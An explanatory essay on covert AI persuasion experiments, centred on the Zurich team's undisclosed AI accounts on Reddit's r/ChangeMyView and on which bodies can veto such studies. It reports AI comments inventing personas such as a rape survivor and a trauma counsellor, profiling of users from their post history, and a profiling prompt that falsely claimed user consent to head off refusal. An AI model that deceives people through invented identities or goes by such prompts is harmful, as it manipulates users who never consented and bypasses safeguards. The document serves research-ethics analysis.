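# Who should be able to veto deceptive field studies of AI persuasion on real users

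## Covert AI persuasion experiments and the people who review them

In covert AI persuasion experiments, researchers have an AI system try to change the opinions of people who do not know that they are talking to a machine, or do not know that they are taking part in research. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can hold a written conversation on almost any subject. If nobody has told the other people in the conversation that the system is an AI, it is called a covert AI interlocutor.

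In most research on AI persuasion, participants sign up, are paid and know they are being studied. The best-known exception took place on the discussion site Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025, when a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. An ethics committee, which reviews research on people before it starts, had given the team non-binding advice. Whether advice is enough, and who should be able to stop such a study if it is not, depends partly on what these experiments measure and what they hide.

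### What a persuasion study measures

A persuasion study estimates how far an attempt at persuasion moved people's opinions from what they would have been without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or to one that doesn't try to persuade them, then compare the two groups' average opinions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a typical design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People recruited through Prolific, a website that pays them to complete studies, rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched each person with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards everyone rated the proposal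 again. If two groups start level and the persuaded group ends at 60 while the control group ends at 52, the effect is eight percentage points. Because ratings involved no money, the team also ran an experiment that let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Months later, the team surveyed participants again to see how much of the change had lasted.

A survey experiment randomly assigns people within a questionnaire they have agreed to fill in. A field experiment does this in a place where people already are, such as an online forum. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, the economist John List (2026) distinguishes two kinds of field experiment. In a framed field experiment, people face real tasks and real stakes but know that they are in a study. In a natural field experiment, they go about their daily business without knowing that a study exists.

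Researchers can run a field study with participants who know they are in one, unlike the people who replied to the Zurich accounts on Reddit. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. These users knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, but not that the chatbot had been instructed to argue against their own position.

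### Why researchers want evidence from the field

Researchers who worry about manipulation by AI want to know how well it would work on people who never volunteered for a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the Zurich team's own summary of its experiment, gives two reasons for studying such people. Paid participants know they are being observed, which may change how they respond. The research is also motivated by the danger of malicious actors, who could use persuasive AI without disclosing it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to converse with members of the public.

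List offers a simple model of the first problem. A person choosing how to act weighs an ordinary payoff, π, against a moral or social-image payoff, M:

$$U = (1-\psi)\,\pi + \psi M$$

The weight ψ lies between 0 and 1, and List assumes that it rises when people know that someone is studying them. Applied to persuasion, this would mean that a paid participant might give ground in order to look open-minded, or to please the researchers. (A forum user has an audience too, of course, so ψ need not fall to zero there.) List then writes the gap between a laboratory estimate and the effect in the natural setting as a sum of four terms:

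$$\tau^{\text{lab}} - \tau^{\circ} = \Delta_S + \Delta_E + \Delta_A + \Delta_P$$

A paid chat study can have four problems at once: it studies the wrong population, the environment is artificial, participants know they are being studied, and only willing people take part.

Researchers need to hide a study only to remove the last two terms in List's equation. They can replace an artificial environment with a natural one and still tell people that research is going on, which is roughly what Velez and colleagues did. Their complaint about survey experiments was that a survey guarantees a persuasive conversation, whereas few people who use a chatbot for their own purposes ever raise a given political topic. That difference alone may be large, since their eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive chat. Researchers can therefore get a good share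 of the value of field evidence without hiding the study, though List's equation does not quantify the rest.

τ° applies only to the people and place studied, and List warns that it may differ from the quantity a policymaker needs. Neither secrecy nor any other design choice removes this problem. The Zurich team worked on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Because its users have asked for an argument, they may be a poor guide to how voters who have not asked for one would respond.

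### Four kinds of concealment

Suppose a woman called Dana writes on a debate forum that her city should keep charging for buses because fares pay for the service. An account named nightroute replies, "I drove a city bus for eleven years." The reply describes passengers attacking drivers over fares and says free buses most help parents who have to fit the school run around a shift. Dana is moved and publicly changes her mind.

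A university team runs nightroute with a language model, and there is no driver. Before the model wrote the reply, a second model inferred from Dana's old posts that she is a mother in her thirties who works shifts.

Dana thinks she has had an argument. She does not know that it was part of a study or that the researchers recorded an outcome from it, and she had no chance to decline. This would be just as true if nightroute were a graduate student instead of an AI.

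She also does not know that the speaker is an AI. This can happen even when people have consented to a study. Participants in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues agreed to take part, but nobody told them whether their partner was a human or a machine. In the experiment behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants consented and learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. Persuasion research does not always need this concealment. The experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) exposed people to an AI that argued for false theories, and the researchers did not hide that it was an AI.

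The bus driver is a false identity, whereas an account with no biography would only have hidden the AI. Dana gave weight to the claimed eleven years of driving, which were part of the argument. People who design such systems can overlook the difference between hiding an AI and inventing a person. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced a prompt planned for the Zurich experiment that prohibited deception and lying about facts but allowed the model to make up a persona with past experiences.

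The second model profiled Dana. An honestly labelled chatbot could do the same, and an anonymous liar could persuade her without profiling her. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the comments from the Zurich accounts and coded references to other people's identities separately from first-person identity claims. Of 1,532 comments, 46% referred to someone else's identity and 43% made a first-person claim, and their counts imply that only about 22% did both. These figures measure profiling imperfectly, because a comment can mention a group that the poster had already named, and an inferred trait can shape a reply without appearing in it. A reader of the thread could not have detected what the system had inferred about Dana.

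Each kind of concealment has a different remedy. Dana would learn about the study from a consent form and about the machine from a label, but neither would necessarily prevent a false biography or a search through her old posts. A label identifying the machine also does not disclose its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) treats identity and purpose as separate disclosures. In an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, one group saw only that the chatbot was an AI, and another learned that it aimed to persuade.

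Researchers define deception as giving participants a false belief about a study, or withholding a fact that would make them feel misled if they discovered it. By that definition, all four can be deceptive, though the invented bus driver is the clearest case.

### Consent, debriefing and review

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research, given beforehand and with enough information to decide. The main American consent rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), known as the Common Rule, which covers research that federal departments conduct, fund or regulate. Investigators must normally tell people that the activity is research and explain its purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks. They must also tell people that they may refuse, or leave at any time, without penalty. An ethics committee can waive consent only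 under set conditions.

Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a teaching page on research ethics, quotes an older American Psychological Association standard for debriefing, under which the investigator explains the nature of the study afterwards and tries to remove any misconceptions. The researchers who had an AI argue for conspiracy theories corrected the false claims before participants left. For Dana, debriefing would mean learning that the driver never existed. By then it would be too late for her to choose whether to take part, and the debriefing might never reach people who read the thread without posting. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) points to the practical limits of debriefing in large or anonymous online studies.

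An ethics committee weighs a study's risks against its likely benefits and checks what the researchers plan to tell participants. In the United States, it is called an institutional review board (IRB). The Common Rule requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no tie to the institution. Several committees can review the same project. Committees at Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reviewed the research for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Some places may have no such committee, and Sen and colleagues note that these committees are far more common in North America than in many other parts of the world.

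Review is advisory when researchers may disregard its outcome without breaking the law or their institution's rules. The Zurich project went through advisory review. A university spokeswoman confirmed to the Washington Post that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had examined it (Vivian Ho, 2025).

Review is binding when a study may not start or continue without the reviewers' approval. IRBs have this power over research that the Common Rule covers. They can demand changes, refuse approval, or suspend it later if researchers depart from the agreed plan or the study causes unexpected serious harm. But studies in certain low-risk categories receive an exempt determination, a finding that they do not need full review. The boards at Yale and Columbia gave one to Velez and colleagues.

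A party has a veto over a study if it can stop the study and no one else involved can override that decision. More than one party can have a veto. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, university officials may block a study that an IRB has approved, but they may not approve one without the IRB's approval, so both have a veto.

### Who might hold a veto

Seven parties could in principle stop an experiment like the one on Dana.

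| Party | How it could stop the study | When it can first act |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Abandon the plan | From the start |
| Ethics committee | Refuse or suspend approval, if its decisions bind | When it receives the plan |
| University | Forbid its staff to proceed | When it hears of the plan |
| Community (a forum's members and moderators) | Refuse permission, remove posts | When someone asks, or when it detects the accounts |
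| Platform (the company that runs the site) | Refuse access, ban accounts | When someone asks, or when it detects the accounts |
| State | Forbid the conduct by law, punish it | Before any plan exists, through general rules |
| Participants | Decline or leave | When they learn of the study |

Researchers and their university hear of a covert study first and have the most to gain from it, since the researchers want the result and the university shares the credit. The forum bears much of the harm and may hear last. Jaidka and Ahmed record that the Zurich team contacted the moderators only after the experiment had ended, so Reddit banned the accounts after they had already been used. A law can apply before a study begins, because it doesn't depend on anyone being told of a particular plan. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which became applicable in August 2026, requires that people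 learn when they are interacting with an AI. But such a rule addresses only one of the four concealments, and someone still has to discover the breach.

Ordinary research ethics lets participants veto their own involvement, and concealing the study takes that veto away. People cannot leave an experiment they have never heard of. At most, they can ask the researchers to delete their data after learning about the study. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView, whom Willison quotes, objected that "it is not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects."

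If participants cannot veto a study themselves, someone else must be able to veto it for them, or it goes ahead on the researchers' judgement alone. Which of the other parties should have that power, and should it apply before the first message is sent, while the experiment is running, or only when the researchers want to use and publish the data?

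## The Zurich experiment on Reddit, 2024–2025

### The review in April 2024

The Zurich researchers applied for ethics review in April 2024, about seven months before their accounts began posting on Reddit. Their application described a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political arguments about values. It contained four studies, and only the Reddit study used AI accounts, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

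The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to the university's press office in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The office added that this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers themselves were responsible for the project.

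If the researchers had followed the advice on platform rules, they could not have run the experiment as they did, because r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments and Reddit itself bans misleading impersonation. They would have had to label their accounts, drop the invented identities or persuade the platform and the forum's moderators to make an exception. The advice on informing participants was less restrictive, because researchers who believe that any warning would ruin an experiment can tell participants nothing until the end and still maintain that they informed them as much as possible.

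The researchers nevertheless called the study "approved" in their own summary and in a message, complete with an approval number, that the forum's moderators later published (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). But The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports, citing the university, that the committee cannot reject a study. The approval number is therefore evidence that a review took place, but not that the study passed a review it could have failed.

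### How the experiment worked

On r/ChangeMyView, a person who starts a discussion can award a "delta" (∆) to a reply that leads them to reconsider or modify their view. The researchers used deltas as their measure of persuasion. As they explain in *Can AI Change Your View?*, their software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

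- In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a model that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past, so that it would match the forum's style.

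In their prompt for the profiling model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The prompt, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, continued, "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The researchers may have included the false statement because they expected that the model might refuse the task if they described it accurately.

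For each post, the system drafted 16 replies. A model acting as judge chose one by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A team member checked the comments for harmful or unethical content, and an account posted the winning reply after a random delay centred on about 15 minutes.

### Was the AI three to six times as persuasive as people?

The researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas at between three and six times the human rate.

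| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
| Other users (baseline) | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

Random assignment makes the three AI conditions comparable with one another. Personalisation barely helped, and its confidence interval overlaps almost completely with that of the generic condition, so the team profiled hundreds of people for no measurable gain in persuasiveness. Training a model on past winning comments seems to have made it less persuasive.

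The comparison with people is much weaker, because the experiment had no human condition. The researchers' baseline was the top-level comments that other users wrote, including hasty ones. They compared these with AI comments that were each chosen from 16 candidates and posted early in the discussion, on posts that software had selected as suitable. A randomised test would have assigned some posts an AI reply and others a reply from a person recruited to write one.

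The researchers partly addressed this problem. Their result held when they controlled for how soon a reply appeared. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and the personalised comments did better than about 99% of them. Among users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year, the figure was 98%. Careless human comments therefore can't explain the whole gap. But frequent users choose which posts to answer, and some may prefer posts by people who are hard to persuade.

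Leaving out deleted posts may also have raised the AI's reported success rate. By the time it wrote its summary, the team had replied to 1,061 posts, but it counted only the 478 that had not been deleted. People who delete a post are probably less likely to have awarded a delta first. The team does not say in its summary whether it also removed deleted posts from the human baseline.

The accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments over the whole experiment, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That rate of 7.7% is a little under three times the human rate and about half the average of the three conditions in the table. It is probably too low, because the total seems to include comments that Reddit had hidden from other users. Still, the choice of which comments to count can roughly halve the AI's apparent advantage.

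The researchers also could not know whether the "human" comments came from humans. As The Atlantic points out, their comparison assumes that nobody else on the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. If skilled users were doing so, the baseline was higher than the true human rate and the study understated the AI's lead. If crude bots were also posting, they would have lowered the baseline and led the study to overstate that lead. Some of the accounts that started discussions may also have been bots, as community members noted after the disclosure.

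A delta also does not establish a lasting change of mind. It is a public acknowledgement on a forum where people are expected to give them, and the team did not ask anyone weeks later whether they still held the new view.

Better evidence now supports the direction of the Zurich result, though not its size. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

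The Zurich team's wider warning that hidden AI could sway public opinion has found less support. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment in which a covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. r/ChangeMyView more closely resembles the open conversation, because its users ask for arguments.

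### What the accounts posted

Reports of the experiment give different totals, most of which can be reconciled. The researchers created 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them, hiding their comments from everyone else although the accounts could still post. The moderators later listed the other 13 as active. The figure of 1,061 in the researchers' summary, written while the experiment was still running, is the number of posts they had answered, not the number of comments. Their final total was 1,783 comments.

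After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed analysed. The archive holds 1,532 comments, 251 fewer than the Zurich researchers counted. The shadow bans can't fully explain the difference, since comments from 33 of the 34 accounts are in the archive. Some of the missing comments may have disappeared before anyone collected them, but nobody has explained the gap.

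Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label each comment. It labeled 42.9% of comments as making first-person identity claims and 64.7% as appealing to direct personal experience. The second figure is higher because a writer can mention having seen something at work without claiming to be a particular kind of person. The comments were themselves written by a language model, which has no personal experiences, so if the labels are right, around two thirds of them relied partly on experiences that never happened.

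The accounts seldom posed as formally qualified experts. Only 3.9% of comments cited education, training or professional expertise, while 74.8% referred to outside sources such as laws or research.

Jaidka and Ahmed checked their identity labels less thoroughly than their labels for cognitive biases. For the identity labels, they reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases and found no systematic errors. They did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same discussions, though earlier studies of the forum found that most human counterarguments make no claim to authority. The archive doesn't record which condition produced each comment, so it can't show whether personalised replies used invented experiences more often than generic ones.

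Some of the invented identities involved serious harm. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A third criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". The CMV Mod Team also found accounts posing as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. If the researchers checked every comment, as they maintain, one of them read and approved each of these.

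These inventions also affect what the experiment measured. The AI could make up whatever experience suited the discussion, while an honest person can draw only on their own. Even if the AI's comments were several times as persuasive as people's, the study can't show how much of the difference came from better arguments and how much from made-up experiences.

### An alleged change of design after the review

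The CMV Mod Team also alleged that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" during the experiment without consulting the committee. If this is right, the committee advised on a milder study than the one that took place, and may never have considered the profiling.

Several details fit the accusation. The committee reviewed a project about political discussion of values. The personalised and fine-tuned arguments match two of the three conditions in the final design. The moderators put both phrases in quotation marks, which suggests they were quoting the researchers or the university, but they did not publish the correspondence.

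The timing is less clear. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the same three conditions for the whole period from November to March and mentions no switch. Either the researchers left out an earlier phase, or they changed the plan before the period they analysed. In its statements to the press, the university repeats the committee's advice but neither confirms nor denies that the design changed afterwards. The accusation is plausible, but it rests on one side's account.

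The researchers' answer to the moderators may explain how such a change could happen. They cited a provision that lets applicants submit a group of studies before settling the details of each. A committee that reviews only an outline has little to compare the finished study with. Even if the committee had been able to refuse the study, it would have needed to see the final design or require the team to submit it.

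### Disclosure and complaint

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They explained what they had done, apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, supplied a draft of the results and a list of accounts, and asked to debrief the forum. The moderators asked them to apologise publicly and not to publish the results. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers refused.

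The moderators then complained to the university. The chair of the ethics committee replied that the committee had issued a formal warning to the study's principal investigator. In future, it would scrutinise such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities beforehand. The committee had no legal authority to prevent publication, and the university thought suppression was "not proportionate" anyway, because the project had produced important insights and its risks, including trauma, were "minimal".

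It is hard to see how the university could have known that the risks were minimal, since the experiment counted deltas and did not measure distress. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst points out that a comment could have humiliated someone or revived a trauma. She thinks that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asks whether people will still trust that they are not arguing with bots, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't.

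The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He announced that Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands", which he did not specify. By 29 April, after three days of publicity, the university was telling reporters that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish, which nearly six weeks of private correspondence had not achieved.

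The researchers also apologised, on 6 May according to an interview published the next day by Alabama Public Radio (2025). According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they expressed regret for the distress they had caused, maintained that they had acted in good faith and promised never to use the dataset again. By then, Retraction Watch had saved a copy of the draft and put it online, so the headline result continued to circulate without the full paper that other researchers would have needed to check it.

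The university promised to investigate the case and its own review process. When Swissinfo reported on the case later in 2025, that inquiry was still open, and the canton's data protection commissioner had not started a formal investigation. The university does not appear to have published any findings since. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) mention the formal warning but no later outcome.

### The researchers' defence

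The researchers mainly argued that the experiment had to be realistic. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes them as saying that "an unaware setting was necessary" to find out how a malicious actor's targets would respond. They also argued that r/ChangeMyView was unusually suitable because people there ask others to argue against them.

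The researchers believed they had kept the risks low. A member of the team had read every comment, and in their view none advocated a harmful position. Together, the accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives around 7,000. The researchers also said the ethics committee had accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's repost of 404 Media's first article, quotes their argument that they had honoured the "spirit" of the ban on bots because a person had reviewed and posted each comment.

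Some facts count in the researchers' favour. They told the moderators about the experiment themselves, and had written while it was running that they would. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who felt violated by the experiment, told the Post that the researchers were probably well-meaning and were right about the dangers of AI. After the experiment became public, one of the researchers wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

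The argument from realism depends on whether researchers could have learned the same thing without secrecy. Even if they couldn't, it doesn't justify everything the team did. An account with no life story would have been just as covert as one that claimed to have survived rape. The personalised condition required people to be unaware of the profiling, but the team could have studied covert persuasion without profiling anyone.

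The other arguments are weaker. A dozen comments a day is a tiny share of the forum's traffic, but each one was a reply to a particular person, and the archive covers 1,515 discussions. The committee may well have accepted that prior consent was impractical, but it also advised the researchers to comply fully with the platform's rules, which they admitted breaking. The moderators who enforce the ban on bots describe the forum as "a decidedly human space", which weakens the claim that the study respected the spirit of the ban.

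### When someone could have stopped it

The committee saw the plan in April 2024 but could only advise on it. Hurst told Horizons that, as a reviewer, she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let people withdraw their data. The moderators have since written that they would have refused permission. A binding requirement to get their permission would therefore have stopped the study without the committee having to reject it. It would also have required little foresight from the committee, and Hurst concedes that she might not have predicted the false therapist or the false abuse victim.

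For at least a few months, the university could have forbidden its staff to run the study. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the study only afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students worked on the project while it was running. If so, the university could no longer stop the study as an employer by the time the first comment appeared, but the researchers could still cite its committee's approval. Making the committee's review binding would not fix this unless approval lapsed when an applicant left.

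The university's account is also hard to reconcile with the formal warning. The university has not explained how it could discipline someone who no longer worked there, or whether the lead researcher who left and the principal investigator it warned were the same person. The data protection commissioner similarly could not tell whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

Reddit came closest to stopping the experiment, apparently without knowing about it. Its automated filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts in the first two weeks, and a spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. But Lee maintained that Reddit had not known about the study. Both statements can be true if Reddit treated the accounts as ordinary spam and never found out who was running them. The researchers could have stopped at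 any time but continued with the remaining 13 accounts.

If the researchers did change the design after the review, a duty to return to the committee would have given it another chance to stop them, provided that it had the power to refuse. The moderators could have removed the comments and banned the accounts from the forum at any time, but they did not learn of the experiment until March 2025, when only publication could still be prevented. The committee told them that it could not block publication, so the decision stayed with the researchers.

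## Advice, conditional approval and veto

The Zurich ethics committee could not forbid the Reddit study. Suppose the university had given it that one power and changed nothing else. The researchers could have avoided a refusal by not applying, or started before the committee answered. Whether a review really binds a research team depends on six questions:

1. Must the team submit the study?
2. Must it wait for an answer before it starts?
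3. Can anyone override a refusal?
4. Does anyone check that the team keeps to the conditions?
5. Must the team come back if it changes the plan?
6. What happens to a team that breaks the rules?

### The rules in Zurich

Switzerland's federal Human Research Act requires authorisation only for research on human disease or on the structure and functioning of the body. The authorisation comes from an ethics committee appointed by the canton (the Swiss equivalent of a state). According to the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018), whether the Act applies depends on a study's aim and usually not on its method. A questionnaire about stress and heart attacks needs the canton's approval because it concerns disease. An experiment on the mental processes of healthy people generally doesn't, even if the researchers deceive them.

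The university's policy lists designs that may harm participants, including experiments on people who do not know they are subjects and experiments that deliberately deceive them. The Reddit study fits both descriptions. But the university did not make review compulsory for these designs. It noted that funders and publishers often demand a review, and told project managers that they "can resort to" their faculty's committee in such cases or if they want a review anyway.

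Staff still get much the same advice. The University of Zurich's web page *Research involving Human Beings* first says that most projects need ethical review and approval. Further down, it says that this is not legally required outside the Act, though the lead researcher "may nevertheless ask" for an evaluation.

The committee that advised the Reddit team follows the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), rules of procedure that took effect in February 2021. It reviews a project only when the project's leaders apply. Within two months it issues an opinion (*Stellungnahme*), which can be positive, negative, or positive on condition that the team makes certain changes. The rules do not require a team to wait for the opinion or to abandon a study after a negative one. They also contain no sanctions, so the committee's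 authority to give the principal investigator a formal warning in 2025, if it had any, must have come from elsewhere.

The committee could therefore have given the Reddit study a negative opinion, but could not have stopped it. It appears to have given a positive or conditional opinion instead, since the researchers quoted an approval number. Calling the study "approved" was also more reasonable than it sounds, because the faculty uses the German word for "approved" in one clause about projects that have passed review.

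Advisers without power can sometimes get their advice followed by going public. The Zurich committee apparently can't do this, because its members have a duty of secrecy and the rules make no exception for a team that ignores their advice. Even if they had expected the researchers to break Reddit's rules, they probably could not have warned the moderators.

### How a study can change without a new review

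As the Reddit researchers told the moderators, the 2020 rules let applicants submit a group of studies before settling every detail. The team "should" apply again if later changes mean it can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the faculty's ethics checklist that it had answered "no" before.

The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät*, the committee's September 2025 guidance for applicants, requires a new application for a changed study if and only if a "no" on the checklist becomes a "yes". The researchers apply this test themselves.

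Requiring a team to return to the committee only when a change alters one of its answers works well for a study that began as harmless, because almost any worrying addition will alter an answer, but it works badly for a study that was worrying from the start. Suppose a team has already admitted that its participants won't know they are in a study, that it will deceive them and that it may violate the norms of their forum. If it later adds software that guesses users' age and ethnicity, those three answers are still "yes", so the team need not return to the committee unless the change affects another answer, such as the one on psychological harm.

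The Reddit team could therefore have switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee, as the moderators allege, and still not have broken this rule. Reviewers would more reliably get a second look if any change to what participants experience, or to the data collected about them, required a new review.

### Zurich after the Reddit case

The committee had promised stricter review, and some of the standards in its September 2025 guidance are demanding. Researchers who deceive people or collect data covertly must explain this to them immediately after data collection. They must also get each person's written consent before using covertly collected data. Under the consent rule, the Reddit team would have had to contact the author of every post it counted and leave out everyone who refused or did not reply.

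The committee also won't register a study once data collection has begun. But a team can decide not to ask for registration, and then these standards don't apply to it.

The University of Zurich's 2026 ethics committee checklist, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit*, helps researchers decide whether to submit an application. It has separate questions about covert participation, deception and whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community. The committee notes that respecting such norms often means planning the research with community representatives. An experiment like the one on Reddit would get at least three "yes" answers. The committee recommends an application if there is even one "yes", but does not require it.

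The notes also say that researchers may sometimes depart from local guidelines if they carefully weigh and justify doing so. Some exception is sensible, since otherwise an extremist forum could prevent research on itself by banning it. But the committee does not specify who must accept the justification, so researchers who don't apply can judge it themselves. On this point, the committee's general guidance is now more permissive than its advice to the Reddit team, which was to comply fully with the platform's rules.

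Swiss universities can require ethics review where federal law does not, and their rules differ. The University of Zurich (2023) adopted rules for its medical faculty's committee under which it, too, reviews projects on application and gives opinions. By contrast, the University of Lucerne's *Ethics Board* must review a study outside the Human Research Act before it starts if the study places stress on the human psyche, though it is debatable whether a covert political argument counts as such stress. *Research Ethics in Switzerland*, an overview by forschungsdaten.info, likewise notes that institutions may impose a duty of review themselves.

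Parliament could also extend the law. The Federal Office of Public Health plans to open a public consultation on a revised Human Research Act in the second quarter of 2027. The changes it is considering include bringing stem cell research into the Act and making enforcement more uniform.

### Comply or explain at HfH

The advisory committee at the Interkantonale Hochschule für Heilpädagogik (HfH), a college in Zurich that trains special-needs teachers, would be harder for researchers to ignore. Researchers there may depart from the committee's advice only if they give reasons, which is a form of the rule known as "comply or explain".

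Under HfH's *Richtlinien über die Ethikkommission der Interkantonalen Hochschule für Heilpädagogik Zürich* (2024), researchers must consult the ethics committee in advance about any project that raises questions of research ethics. Two of its members usually assess the project and report to the body that approves it. The committee can only make recommendations, but researchers who do not follow one must justify this in writing, and the approving body must agree.

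The people who most want to run the study therefore no longer make the final decision. Someone else has to read the objection and accept responsibility for overriding it, which a cautious administrator may be reluctant to do. However, the approving body is likely to be part of the same college, which benefits if the project succeeds. The college's leadership also elects the committee and can dismiss members for serious breaches of duty, though it is barred from sitting on the committee or instructing it.

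HfH's rule would suit disagreements about details, such as how to word a debriefing. It gives less protection against a project that the whole institution wants.

### Binding decisions at Utrecht

At Utrecht University's humanities faculty, researchers need a formal letter of approval before they recruit anyone or collect data. Under the university's *Regulations Faculty Ethics Assessment Committee Humanities* (2025), two committee members can approve a routine study, but a full chamber of the committee must decide by majority vote on a study that uses deception. The approval lapses if the researchers change the participants, the way they collect data, or the burden or risk involved. Zurich has no similarly broad rule for changes to an approved study.

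If a team starts a study without approval, the committee can't approve it later and will only state whether it would have. The faculty publishes the number, title and date of each approved application, so a forum moderator who received an approval number could check it.

The committee's decision binds the researchers, but it may not be a veto. Researchers can object to a refusal, first to the chamber and then to the faculty board, and the regulations do not specify whether the board can approve a study that the chamber has refused.

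The committee also has few ways to enforce its decisions. If it sees serious risks and cannot agree with a researcher on how to reduce them, it can report the dispute to the research director, who can pass it to the vice-dean and from there to the dean. The regulations specify no penalty. Participants can complain to the committee's secretary, but they learn this from the information letter, which people in a covert experiment do not get beforehand. The committee therefore cannot count on them to report a breach while the experiment is running.

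### Criminal penalties for unauthorised medical research

Swiss cantonal committees have the strongest sanctions of the five models. Under the Swiss Confederation's *Human Research Act*, anyone who runs a covered study without authorisation, or departs from the authorised plan, can be fined. If they do so wilfully and endanger participants' health, they can go to prison for up to three years. A committee can suspend or revoke its authorisation if participants' health or safety is at risk. Researchers may appeal against its decisions, but not by arguing only that the committee should have weighed the study differently.

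Zurich's cantonal committee seldom uses these powers. According to its annual report, KEK Zürich's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), it was responsible for assessing 762 applications in 2025 and refused 20 projects. It revoked no authorisations and suspended no studies, and there were no criminal proceedings. The threat of punishment may deter researchers from breaking the rules. Some breaches may also go unnoticed, because the committee does not itself check whether researchers follow their plans, although it can ask outside institutions to do so. In the one case of non-compliance the report describes, the committee required a plan to correct the problem.

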